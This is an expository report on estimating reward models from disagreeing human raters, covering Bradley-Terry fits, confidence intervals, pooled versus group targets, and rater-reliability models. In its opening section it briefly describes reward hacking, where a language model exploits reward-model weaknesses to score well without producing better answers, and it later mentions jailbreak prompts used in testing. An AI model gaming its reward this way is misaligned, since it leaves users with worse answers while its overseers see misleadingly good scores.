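# Learning rewards from raters who differ, with confidence intervals

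## Comparisons, reward models and confidence intervals

A reward model gives each of a language model's answers a numerical score. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit the model so that its scores make those picks likely. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of steering language models towards answers that people prefer. The scores are estimates with some error, because the number of judgements is finite and the people who make them differ in how carefully they judge and in what they want. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that reflects part of this error, and the main difficulty is knowing which part.

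In this report, a *rater* is a person who compares or scores answers (also called an annotator, teacher or user in some papers). A *comparison* is one rater's judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The *reward* is the unobserved number that expresses how good an answer to a prompt is.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes a training pipeline with three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate answers that people wrote. But good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, so in the second stage raters compare the model's answers, and developers train the reward model on the results.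 In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. Without that penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses of the reward model and produce answers that score well without being better, a failure known as reward hacking.

Developers also use reward models after training. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists this as a standard use of reward models, alongside reinforcement learning. In both uses, developers normally treat the score as exact. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) object in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* that scores alone don't show whether one answer is better than another or whether the gap is estimation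 noise.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting from picks to scores takes an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 as a model of "playing strengths" and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, according to the history in Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. For two answers A and B to one prompt it sets

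P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The log-odds of preferring A, log(P/(1 − P)), equal the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 means an even split, a difference of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Developers train the model by maximum likelihood estimation, which means looking for the reward function that maximizes the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to the observed choices.

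The reward function needs some form, and the simplest useful one is linear. A feature map φ turns a prompt s and an answer a into a list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a).

The features usually come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, so they have no names. There are 768 of them for the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. The weights θ must be estimated from the comparisons. For two answers to the same prompt, the reward difference is θᵀz, where z = φ(s, A) − φ(s, B) is the difference of their features. Fitting the reward is then a logistic regression of the raters' choices on z, with no intercept. Suppose there were only two features, accuracy and length in hundreds of words, with weights 2 and −0.5. If one answer were half a point more accurate and a hundred words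 longer than its rival, its reward would be 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 higher, and raters would prefer it 62% of the time.

These formulas depend only on reward differences, so adding 5 to every reward changes no choice probability. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt changes nothing either. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it. Reward differences within a prompt can be identifiable, but reward levels are not. In the linear model, a feature that describes only the prompt has the same value for both answers, so it drops out of z and its weight in θ is undetermined. Analysts therefore adopt a convention, such as making the rewards sum to zero or giving one reference answer a reward of zero. An interval for a single answer's reward depends on that convention, but an interval for the difference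 between two answers to the same prompt does not.

The model can also be wrong. Fang and colleagues point out that it implies one consistent ordering of the options, so it cannot reproduce cyclic preferences, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the form given here, it also treats all raters as interchangeable. Joint models add parameters for each rater, which makes them harder to fit.

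### An interval for one reward difference

Suppose that 100 raters each compare answers A and B once, and 73 prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting probability that a rater prefers A is 0.73, so the estimated reward difference is log(0.73/0.27) = 0.99. A confidence interval indicates how far off this estimate might be.

The answer starts from the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely the data let us estimate a parameter. It is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood. A sharp peak means that few values of the parameter fit the data well. For one comparison, the information about the reward difference is P(1 − P), here 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197. In the linear model with many weights, the information is a matrix, P(1 − P)zzᵀ. A comparison provides little information when its outcome is nearly certain. If 98% of raters preferred A, each comparison would provide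 about a tenth as much information as at 73%, because reward differences of 3.9 and 5 both predict near-unanimity.

Information from independent observations adds up, as *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) shows for yes-or-no outcomes, among others, so the 100 comparisons together carry 19.7 units. In large samples, the variance of the estimate is the inverse of the information. The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, the typical amount by which the estimate would vary if someone repeated the study with new raters. Here it is 1/√19.7 = 0.23. With several parameters, the information is a matrix, and the standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of its inverse, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out for maximum likelihood in general.

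In large samples the estimate is also approximately normally distributed around the true value, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. The 95% *confidence interval* is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.55 to 1.44. This interval corresponds to between 63% and 81% of raters preferring A.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
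|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward difference | log(0.73/0.27) | 0.99 |
| Fisher information | 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 | 19.7 |
| Standard error | 1/√19.7 | 0.23 |
| 95% confidence interval | estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 0.55 to 1.44 |

This method gives no finite estimate when the raters are unanimous. If all 100 raters had preferred A, the likelihood would have kept rising as the reward difference grew. Adding a penalty on large rewards, or a prior distribution, makes the estimate finite, but it then depends partly on the penalty or the prior.

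### What the 95% promises

The 95% describes the procedure. If someone repeated the study many times, each time with 100 fresh raters, and computed an interval from each dataset, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true reward difference. A procedure's *coverage* is the share of repeated datasets in which the interval contains the *target*, the quantity it is meant to capture. The *nominal level* is the coverage the procedure is built to reach, here 95%. Actual coverage can differ from the nominal level, and a method whose 95% intervals cover the target 70% of the time is a bad method even if its intervals are narrow.

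The true value is either inside a particular interval or outside it, and a probability statement about it would also need a prior distribution, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Saying that the true difference has a 95% chance of lying between 0.55 and 1.44 is therefore a mistake, and they list it among the common misreadings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found this mistake in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience. Greenland and colleagues also calculate that a second, equally precise study has only an 83% chance, rather than 95%, of producing an estimate inside the first study's 95% interval, because both estimates vary.

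These results depend on several assumptions. In the example, the raters must be a random draw from the population whose preferences are at issue, and one rater's choice must not influence another's. The sample must be large enough for the normal approximation. The analyst must not have picked this pair of answers out of many because its result looked striking. The Bradley-Terry formula adds no real assumption here, because with only two answers some reward difference fits any split of the votes exactly. It does add one when there are three or more answers, or when the rewards of different answers depend on shared features. Greenland and colleagues call the confidence interval "only a best-case measure" of uncertainty because it leaves out the chance that the model is wrong.

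### Sampling error and disagreement

Now suppose that 10,000 raters take part and 7,300 prefer A. The estimate is still 0.99, but the standard error falls by a factor of ten and the interval shrinks to 0.95 to 1.04. The larger study reduces *sampling error*, the part of the uncertainty that comes from asking only some of the people. The raters still disagree as much as before, with 27% preferring B, but that share is now measured more precisely. A narrow interval around a reward difference therefore does not mean that raters agree. Machine-learning papers make a similar distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data, and aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in choices that remains when data are plentiful.

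What the 27% consists of is a separate matter, and the vote count cannot settle it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices determine the overall split and leave open where the split comes from. Applied to the example, their result means that at least these populations would all produce 73 votes in 100 on average:

- Every rater leans towards A and picks it with probability 0.73 on any given occasion.
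- 73% of raters always prefer A and 27% always prefer B.
- 46% of raters always prefer A, and the other 54% have no preference and toss a coin because the form demands an answer.

Asking the same rater twice distinguishes the three populations. Two different raters disagree 39% of the time in all three, but one rater asked twice reverses the first answer 39% of the time in the first population, never in the second, and 27% of the time in the third. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement between people, and that a "no preference" button measures the hidden indifference. Their experiments use synthetic data, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show which population real raters resemble.

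Raters sometimes reverse their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. So a good part of the apparent disagreement between raters may come from individual raters being inconsistent. The study is small, however. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a confidence interval of roughly 57% to 79% for the overall figure of 68.0%, and an accurate interval is probably wider because the comparisons came from only ten people.

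The same caution applies to the reward difference. When each rater makes one comparison, noisy raters and divided raters give the same standard error. But suppose the 100 comparisons came from ten raters who each judged the same pair ten times. If those raters had fixed opinions, the study would contain ten independent pieces of information instead of 100, and the correct standard error would be about 0.71, but the formula would still give 0.23.

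### The PRISM dataset

Work on differences between raters needs data that record who judged what. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected one much-used dataset, PRISM, in November and December 2023 and describe it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, filled in a survey on their background (including age, gender, education, religion and country), how they use language models, and how they want such models to behave. According to the published version of the paper, 1,396 of them went on to talk with language models. They held 8,011 conversations and scored 68,371 answers from 21 models, about 49 answers per rater.

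Participants began each conversation by writing a prompt, either on any subject or, when asked, on personal values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each later turn. Analysts can turn the scores into comparisons by treating the higher-scored answer in each pair as the preferred one. Four scores yield six comparisons, but these are not independent because they all come from one rater and the same four slider positions.

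Every score carries a pseudonymous identifier for the rater, which links it to the survey and to that person's other scores. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used these identifiers to link new judgements from 530 of the participants to those they had made two years earlier. All of PRISM's participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leans White, Western and educated, which limits how well it represents humanity. The models were also instructed to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. Because participants wrote their own prompts, no pair of answers was judged by anywhere near 100 raters. A reward model therefore has to use the features to pool information across prompts, which makes the confidence interval depend more on its assumptions.

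The data contain both sampling error and disagreement among raters. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and ranked the models by their ratings, the rankings varied so much that the top ten models came out fairly even. Larger samples would make the ranking more stable but would not produce a model that suits everyone. In the sample matched to the United States census, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the four on offer.

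## Deciding which reward to estimate when raters disagree

When raters disagree, "the reward" can mean several different quantities, and the best answer can depend on which one is used. An analyst has to choose one before computing a confidence interval, because coverage is defined only for a specific target. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe this choice, more than fitting richer models, as the central statistical challenge of heterogeneous feedback.

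### The candidate targets

Take two answers A and B to one prompt, and let d_i be the reward difference between them for rater i, positive if the rater favours A. The main candidates are:

- a common reward difference d, which raters follow with different reliabilities b_i, so that d_i = b_i d
- the population average, which is the mean of d_i over all raters
- a subgroup's average, such as the mean over raters from one country
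- each rater's own difference d_i
- a robust aggregate, such as the reward of whichever group does worst under an answer.

A common reward makes sense when raters can be right or wrong. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) contrast asking which smartphone company is the biggest with asking which one makes the best phones. Raters can be mistaken about the first question, so it is reasonable to give careful raters more influence. In their work on uncertainty quantification, Liu and colleagues estimate a common reward for everyone and treat raters with negative reliability as non-expert or adversarial. Doing this for the second question would be strange, because it would treat a minority with settled tastes as bad raters.

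The population average suits a single model that has to serve everyone. It counts each person equally and gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones. It is the usual measure of welfare in economics, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) note in *The Sign Estimator*.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, add an argument from identifiability, since choices don't reveal what constant to add to each group's rewards. Suppose one group gives A and B rewards of 1 and 0, and an equally large group gives them 0 and 3. Adding 10 to both of the second group's rewards changes no choice probability, and B's average reward is still 1 higher than A's. But the worst-off group's reward is now higher under A (1 against 0). If we subtract 10 instead, it is higher under B (−7 against −10). They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted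 sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem, and they see little reason for unequal weights in most cases.

Despite the proof, an analyst can still legitimately prioritize the worst-off group, but must also fix a common zero, such as a reference answer that every group is assumed to value equally, and defend that choice. Shirali and colleagues call the form of aggregation a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

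Comparisons also cannot identify the average reward without some assumption about raters' reliability. A rater's choices reveal only the product of reliability and reward difference, so someone who picks B 95% of the time may strongly prefer B or may just judge carefully. Averaging rewards across raters treats the two cases as the same. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) avoids the problem by assuming that all raters share a known noise level.

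Subgroup rewards show who gains and who loses from a given answer. Individual rewards are the natural target for a system that adapts to its user, but they are hard to estimate because each person provides little data. Park and colleagues describe a trade-off: a separate reward for each rater avoids bias but is estimated from few comparisons, while a reward for a cluster of similar raters is more precise but somewhat wrong for each member. As a compromise for individual rewards, they learn a small set of features from everyone's comparisons and estimate only the weights on those features separately for each rater.

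### What a pooled fit converges to

Standard reward models use a *pooled fit*, which fits one reward to all comparisons as if a single rater had made them. For one pair of answers, the pooled fit converges to the log-odds of the overall vote, which generally differs from all of the targets above.

A variant of an example from Aouad and colleagues shows the problem for preference differences. Suppose that 70% of raters have a reward difference of +1 and 30% have −3. The average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average. The first group picks A with probability 0.731 and the second with probability 0.047, so A's overall share of the votes is

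0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526.

The pooled fit therefore tends to log(0.526/0.474) = +0.10, which favours A. If every comparison comes from a different rater, the large-sample formula implies that the pooled 95% interval contains the raters' average, −0.2, in about 67% of datasets with 100 comparisons, but only 14% with 400 and 0.2% with 1,000. The interval contains +0.10 about 95% of the time at all three sizes, so neither its width nor resampling would reveal the problem.

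This happens because the choice curve flattens. A rater with a difference of −3 already picks B 95% of the time, so a much stronger dislike of A can add only five more percentage points. If the minority's difference were −10, the average would be −2.3, but the pooled fit would still tend to +0.05. Aouad and colleagues derive a general version for linear rewards when the feature differences follow a normal distribution. The pooled weights are then proportional to a weighted mean of the raters' own weights, in which each rater counts in proportion to the average variance of their choices, P(1 − P). Raters with the firmest views therefore count least. In the example, this variance is 0.197 for a member of the majority and 0.045 for a member of the minority.

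Differences in reliability distort the fit more mildly. Suppose the true difference in reward between A and B is 1 for everyone, but half the raters have reliability 2 and half have reliability 0.2. Their probabilities of picking A are 0.881 and 0.550, so the overall share picking A is 0.715 and the pooled fit tends to 0.92. That differs from both the true difference and the true difference times the mean reliability, which is 1.1. As long as all reliabilities are positive, the overall vote on each pair still favours the better answer.

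Rescaling the reward cannot correct this distortion. If A exceeds B by 1 and B exceeds a third answer C by 1, the votes imply a difference of 0.92 for each neighbouring pair but only 1.33 for A against C. A Bradley-Terry model would need the last difference to be 1.84, the sum of the other two, so no single reward reproduces all three vote shares.

The two kinds of difference can also produce identical votes. A difference of +1 shared by all raters, with 70% of them at reliability 1 and 30% at reliability −3, gives the same vote share as the first example. The table lists each target's value for those votes.

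| Target | Reward of A minus reward of B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common reward, minority treated as unreliable | +1 | A |
| Population average | −0.2 | B |
| Majority group's reward | +1 | A |
| Minority group's reward | −3 | B |
| Worst-off group's reward, with B as the common zero | −3 | B |
| Limit of the pooled fit | +0.10 | A |

We cannot determine which row is appropriate from more votes on this pair. Votes by the same raters on other pairs can help, because a rater with reliability −3 would have to favour the worse answer everywhere, including on questions with a checkable answer. If the raters in the minority reject A but favour the correct answers to arithmetic questions, they probably have different preferences rather than negative reliability.

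### Several answers and the Borda count

With more than two answers, a single pooled reward generally cannot match the population's choice probabilities on every pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the pooled fit converges to the reward whose choice probabilities are closest to the population's. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair appears in the data. The pooled fit therefore has a well-defined target, but that target depends partly on which pairs the data collectors chose.

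Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the resulting order of the answers is by *Borda count* if the model can give every answer any reward and pairs appear equally often. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other answers. The name comes from a voting rule that produces the same ranking.

The reason lies in how maximum likelihood works. At the best fit, the number of wins that the model predicts for each answer must equal the number it actually had:

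Σ_b σ(r_A − r_b) = Σ_b P(A preferred to b).

The left side is the same increasing function of the reward for every answer, so an answer with more wins has a higher reward. The strength of raters' preferences affects this order only through the choice probabilities. When rewards depend on shared features, the equality may not hold for every answer, and the Borda order only approximates the order of the rewards.

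Shirali and colleagues illustrate one consequence with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of rater:

| Rater type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but the pooled fit ranks it first because it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others. It wins this often because two of the three rater types mildly prefer it in each comparison.

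The pooled order can be wrong even when most raters prefer the option with the higher average reward in every pair. Suppose that 51% of raters prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C, and that A has the highest average reward and C the lowest. A's average win rate is 53% and B's is 69.5%, so the pooled fit ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such populations exist.

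The Borda count also changes with the mix of answers in the data. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% reverses the pooled order of the other two, even with unlimited data and unchanged preferences. They also estimated group rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions (20%), some change in how often the options appear would alter the ranking, and for 136 it would alter the top choice. These calculations use survey answers and an assumed choice model, so they show that realistic disagreement is enough to cause the problem, but not how often it occurs in reward modelling.

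Anthropic's HH-RLHF data provides more direct evidence, because the source of disagreement is known. Raters picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of the prompts, and the pooled model did so for 25.1%. But the harmlessness model was about as accurate as chance at judging helpfulness, at 49.5% against 68.2% for the pooled model. Neither model's weakness is due to sampling error, so more comparisons of the same kind would not remove it.

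### What it takes to learn the average

If each rater makes one comparison and nobody records who made it, the average reward is not identifiable. The 70/30 population and one where every rater has a difference of +0.10 produce the same votes, but their averages have opposite signs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover even the order of the average rewards from such data, however many comparisons it has. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous choice model.

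Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average reward can be lost when raters disagree. They put every rater's rewards between 0 and 1 and use a parameter β to set how strongly choices depend on differences in reward. At β = 5, a rater picks an answer with reward 1 over an answer with reward 0 99.3% of the time. With one comparison per rater and many possible answers, no method can then guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average reward. In their example, a small minority values one answer highly and a large majority very slightly prefers every other answer. The groups are sized so that every comparison is equally likely to go either way.

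The pooled fit guarantees at least 16% in this setting. When the language model must also stay close to its starting point, as in ordinary training, the pooled fit's guarantee shrinks exponentially with β. Nash learning, which looks for a way of answering that no alternative beats in an average vote, keeps the 39% guarantee in both settings. These guarantees are for the worst case, and the loss for a typical population may be much smaller.

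Asking each rater several times about the same pair makes progress possible. Aiyer and Shao start from the series

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ_k [p^k − (1 − p)^k]/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

where p is one rater's probability of picking A. The term p^k is the chance that the rater picks A k times in a row, so k repeated comparisons suffice to estimate it. With m repeats, an analyst can estimate the first m terms without bias, and the error from the missing terms shrinks exponentially as m grows. If W of the m choices favour A, the estimate is H_W − H_(m−W), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. In the 70/30 population, the mean of this estimate over raters is +0.05 with one comparison each, is still slightly positive with seven, and turns negative with eight.

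Aiyer and Shao prove that no method does fundamentally better. The number of repeats must grow with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average reward that matters, so each tenfold reduction in Δ adds roughly the same number of repeats.

Fitting each rater's reward separately and averaging the results does much worse. Individual estimates based on few comparisons are often infinite, and capping them at a plausible maximum introduces a bias that can be as large as order 1/√m. Averaging over more raters doesn't remove this bias, so the interval narrows around the wrong value, just as it does with the pooled fit. The required number of repeats then grows with 1/Δ².

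All of this assumes that repeated choices are independent given the rater's reward. A rater who remembers the first answer and copies it adds no information. Existing data also contain few votes per rater. Aiyer and Shao point out that an early dataset from the comparison website LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were not repeats of one comparison.

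Shirali and colleagues examine what two other kinds of rater information would allow. They work mainly with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, though similar reasoning applies to rewards. The first kind of information is only that the same rater made two particular comparisons. The method uses such pairs to estimate how much choice probabilities vary between raters, then uses this variance to make an approximate correction. In their simulations, with three types of rater arranged symmetrically, the correction moved the model towards the answers with the highest average reward. The correction doesn't always help. In the 70/30 example, it shifts the estimate from 0.10 to 0.17, further from −0.2, because it accounts for the spread of preferences but not their skew.

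The second kind is full information, in which one rater of every type judges every pair. A consistent method exists in this case, meaning one that converges to the right answer as data grow. It uses only the pairs on which all types agree. With K equally common types, the odds that all of them pick A rather than B are the product of the individual odds, so

log[P(all pick A)/P(all pick B)] = Σ_u d_u = K × average difference,

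where d_u is the difference for type u. The averaging that a single vote cannot do happens here because probabilities multiply and their logarithms add.

Using only unanimous verdicts wastes almost all of the data. Suppose ten raters judge each pair in the 70/30 example, seven from the majority and three from the minority. The log-odds of a unanimous verdict are exactly −2, ten times the raters' average log-odds of −0.2, but all ten agree only about once in 10,000 times.

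Shirali and colleagues prove that direct training cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types of rater, every consistent loss function of the form they consider must ignore the cases where raters disagree. An analyst must therefore either accept some bias or discard most of the data. In an experiment with three simulated types who preferred answers of different lengths, a reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for a pooled fit. But the experimenters redrew the three types' choices for each pair until all three agreed, and the comparison does not account for the extra labels this required.

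They suggest solving this by estimating a reward for each type and then averaging. This uses every comparison and is consistent, provided that the analyst knows the types and has enough data on each. It also helps with confidence intervals, because the uncertainty of the average can be calculated from that of each type's reward by the ordinary rules for sums.

### Combining the rewards of several parties

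The same two steps apply when the raters represent distinct parties, such as customers and regulators, who know that a single model will serve them all. Park and colleagues first estimate each party's reward, then combine the estimates using a rule from a family that satisfies six axioms of social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. A rule other than a weighted sum again requires the parties' rewards to be measured from a common zero.

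Raters with a stake in the result may misreport their preferences. Under the Borda count, a rater can help a favourite by voting against its closest rival, whatever the rival's merits, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled reward models inherit this weakness. The average reward is also vulnerable to exaggeration. A rater who slightly prefers A can gain influence by picking it every time, because those choices look the same as those of a rater who strongly prefers A.

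Park and colleagues propose a remedy in which raters report probabilities over the answers and bear a cost that makes honest reporting their best strategy. This assumes that raters want the combined opinion to be close to their own and the cost to be low. Without some such scheme, a confidence interval for the aggregate describes what raters report, and we don't know how often it covers what they actually want.

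### When pooling is the right choice

Pooling needs no rater identifiers, no repeats and no model of the population, and under some conditions it ranks answers in the same order as the average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders agree when raters' deviations from the average reward are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, with a mild condition on its shape. Roughly, people must disagree about all answers to the same extent. This requirement fails when people disagree much more about some answers than others, as they do on most controversial topics.

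Aouad and colleagues instead assume symmetry, meaning that each deviation from the average is as common as its opposite. On every pair, the majority then favours the answer with the higher average reward. A linear reward fitted to the pooled votes can still be biased, because it has to fit many pairs at once. They therefore propose a *sign estimator*, which chooses weights to match as many individual votes as possible instead of maximizing the likelihood. It recovers the direction of the average weights but not their length, so it can show which answer is better on average but not by how much. This rules out an interval for the reward difference. The bound on its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times the data instead of the usual four.

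They tested the estimator on 200 simulated raters, using choice probabilities that a language model generated from real people's survey answers. Although symmetry did not hold exactly, the sign estimator cut the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the choices implied by the true average from about 12% to 8%. Even with 200,000 comparisons, both estimators remained far from the true direction, an error that a sampling-based interval would not account for.

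In other cases, the vote itself matters. An average doesn't help a developer who wants to know which of two answers most users would pick, because a minority with strong preferences can reverse it. For this purpose, 52.6% is the correct number to report in the 70/30 example.

In a contrary example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Pooling therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which benefits many people slightly and harms a few people greatly. They also warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If the target is the majority view, the pooled interval for a single pair is valid without adjustment, and converting its endpoints into vote shares shows what it covers. With several answers, the target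 also depends on the mix of pairs compared, so the analyst has to choose that mix deliberately, for instance by weighting comparisons to match the answers users will see.

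## Choosing a model of how raters differ

Estimating any target other than the majority view requires a model that connects each rater's choices to that target. The main candidates all keep the Bradley-Terry formula, in which rater i prefers A to B with probability σ(d_i). Here σ is the logistic function and d_i is the reward difference behind that rater's choices. The models differ in their formula for d_i.

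In the table, p is the number of reward features, m the number of raters, q the number of background coefficients, g the number of prompt types, and K the number of groups or components, which the analyst chooses. The last column applies each formula to PRISM, with m = 1,396, g = 22 and K = 3. The values p = 2,048 and q = 37 come from Liu and colleagues' work on uncertainty quantification, which used 42,306 comparisons from the first turns of the conversations, about 30 per rater.

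| Model | d_i | Free parameters | In PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | θᵀz | p | 2,048 |
| One reliability per rater | b_i θᵀz | p + m − 1 | 3,443 |
| Reliability from background | (ψ₀(x_i) + γᵀψ(x_i)) θᵀz | p + q | 2,085 |
| Reliability by prompt type | b_ik θᵀz, for prompt type k | p + mg − 1 | 32,759 |
| Latent groups | θ_cᵀz, for a rater in group c | Kp + K − 1 | 6,146 |
| Shared components | w_iᵀVz | Kp + Km − K² | 10,323 |
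| Smooth preferences over J fixed items | g_i(η_A) − g_i(η_B) | about (m + J(J − 1)/2)R | no fixed items |

A separate reward for every rater would take almost 2.9 million parameters, so every model here borrows information across raters in some way.

### One reliability number per rater

The simplest extension of the pooled fit multiplies the reward difference, which all raters share, by rater i's reliability b_i. A negative reliability reverses the preference, so if the reward difference is 1, a rater with reliability −1 picks the better answer only 27% of the time. The model suits questions with a right answer, when the same people judge many pairs and some are more careful than others.

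A model with a separate reliability for each rater needs rater identities and a fair number of comparisons from each person. Suppose a rater of reliability 1 judges five pairs that each have a reward difference of 1. The rater has a 21% chance of choosing the better answer all five times, which makes the maximum likelihood estimate of their reliability infinite. With 20 such comparisons this almost never happens, but the standard error is still about 0.5, even if the rewards are known exactly. Reducing it to 0.2 takes about 127 comparisons. Analysts with less data can treat the reliabilities as draws from a population distribution, which pulls the estimates for poorly measured raters towards the average.

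The parameters are identifiable only if the feature differences z vary in every direction, the common reward varies across answers, and the analyst fixes the scale.

### The scale problem

If we double θ and halve every reliability b_i, each product b_iθᵀz stays the same, and so does every choice probability. We therefore can't tell the two versions apart, however much data we have. We have to fix one number, and this choice determines the units of everything else.

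Suppose that for one pair of answers, raters in a baseline group have d_i = 0.8 and raters in an equally large comparison group have d_i = 1.2. All four rows below describe these raters correctly.

| What the analyst fixes | Baseline reliability | Comparison reliability | Gap between groups | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reliability = 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Baseline reliability = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
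| Comparison reliability = 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| Gap between groups = 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |

A confidence interval for the reward difference therefore means little unless the reader knows which convention was used. One advantage of fixing the mean reliability at 1 is that the common reward difference then equals the population average of d_i. Ratios of reliabilities, ratios of reward differences, and each rater's own d_i are the same under every convention.

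If reliabilities can be negative, the data also don't determine the sign of θ, because reversing the signs of θ and all reliabilities leaves every probability unchanged. Setting the baseline reliability to 1 assumes that the baseline raters are right and that anyone who consistently opposes them is wrong. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, for example, reliability depends on a normally distributed background variable and shares its sign. Half of the simulated raters therefore tend to prefer the option with the lower reward, and which half depends only on the sign convention.

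### Reliability from rater background

Many datasets contain too few comparisons per person to estimate individual reliabilities, but include a survey of the raters. Liu and colleagues therefore make reliability a function of a rater's background x:

b(x) = ψ₀(x) + γᵀψ(x).

They write σ(x) for this function, but here σ stands for the logistic function. The analyst chooses ψ₀ and ψ in advance and estimates only the coefficients γ.

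The approach comes from research on consumer choice, where a 2010 model by Fiebig, Keane and colleagues allowed for differences in both scale (reliability) and coefficients (preferences). In the version Liu and colleagues use, an answer's appeal to a rater is the rater's reliability b(x) times the answer's reward, plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, so doubling the reliability has the same effect as halving the noise. The rater picks the answer with more appeal. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws has a logistic distribution, which gives the choice probability σ(b(x)θᵀz).

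The term ψ₀ fixes the scale of θ and γ. Without it, reliability would be γᵀψ(x), and we could double θ and halve γ without changing the probability of the data. Setting ψ₀ = 1 prevents this by giving a rater with ψ(x) = 0 a reliability of 1.

Liu and colleagues require that ψ₀ is not zero everywhere. This is necessary but not sufficient, because ψ₀ must also not be a linear combination of the features in ψ. If ψ₀ = 1 and ψ also contains a constant, γ can absorb any change of scale. Their separate assumption about the Fisher information rules this case out, but it is easy to violate by accident when coding survey answers as yes-or-no indicators:

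- If ψ₀ is the indicator for one age band and ψ contains the other age bands plus every category of religion, the religion indicators add up to 1. Subtracting the other age bands from that sum gives ψ₀, so the scale is free again.
- If the analyst drops one category of each variable and includes no constant, a rater who belongs to all the dropped categories has reliability 0 by construction.

Setting ψ₀ = 1 and dropping one category per variable avoids both problems, provided that the baseline raters do follow the reward.

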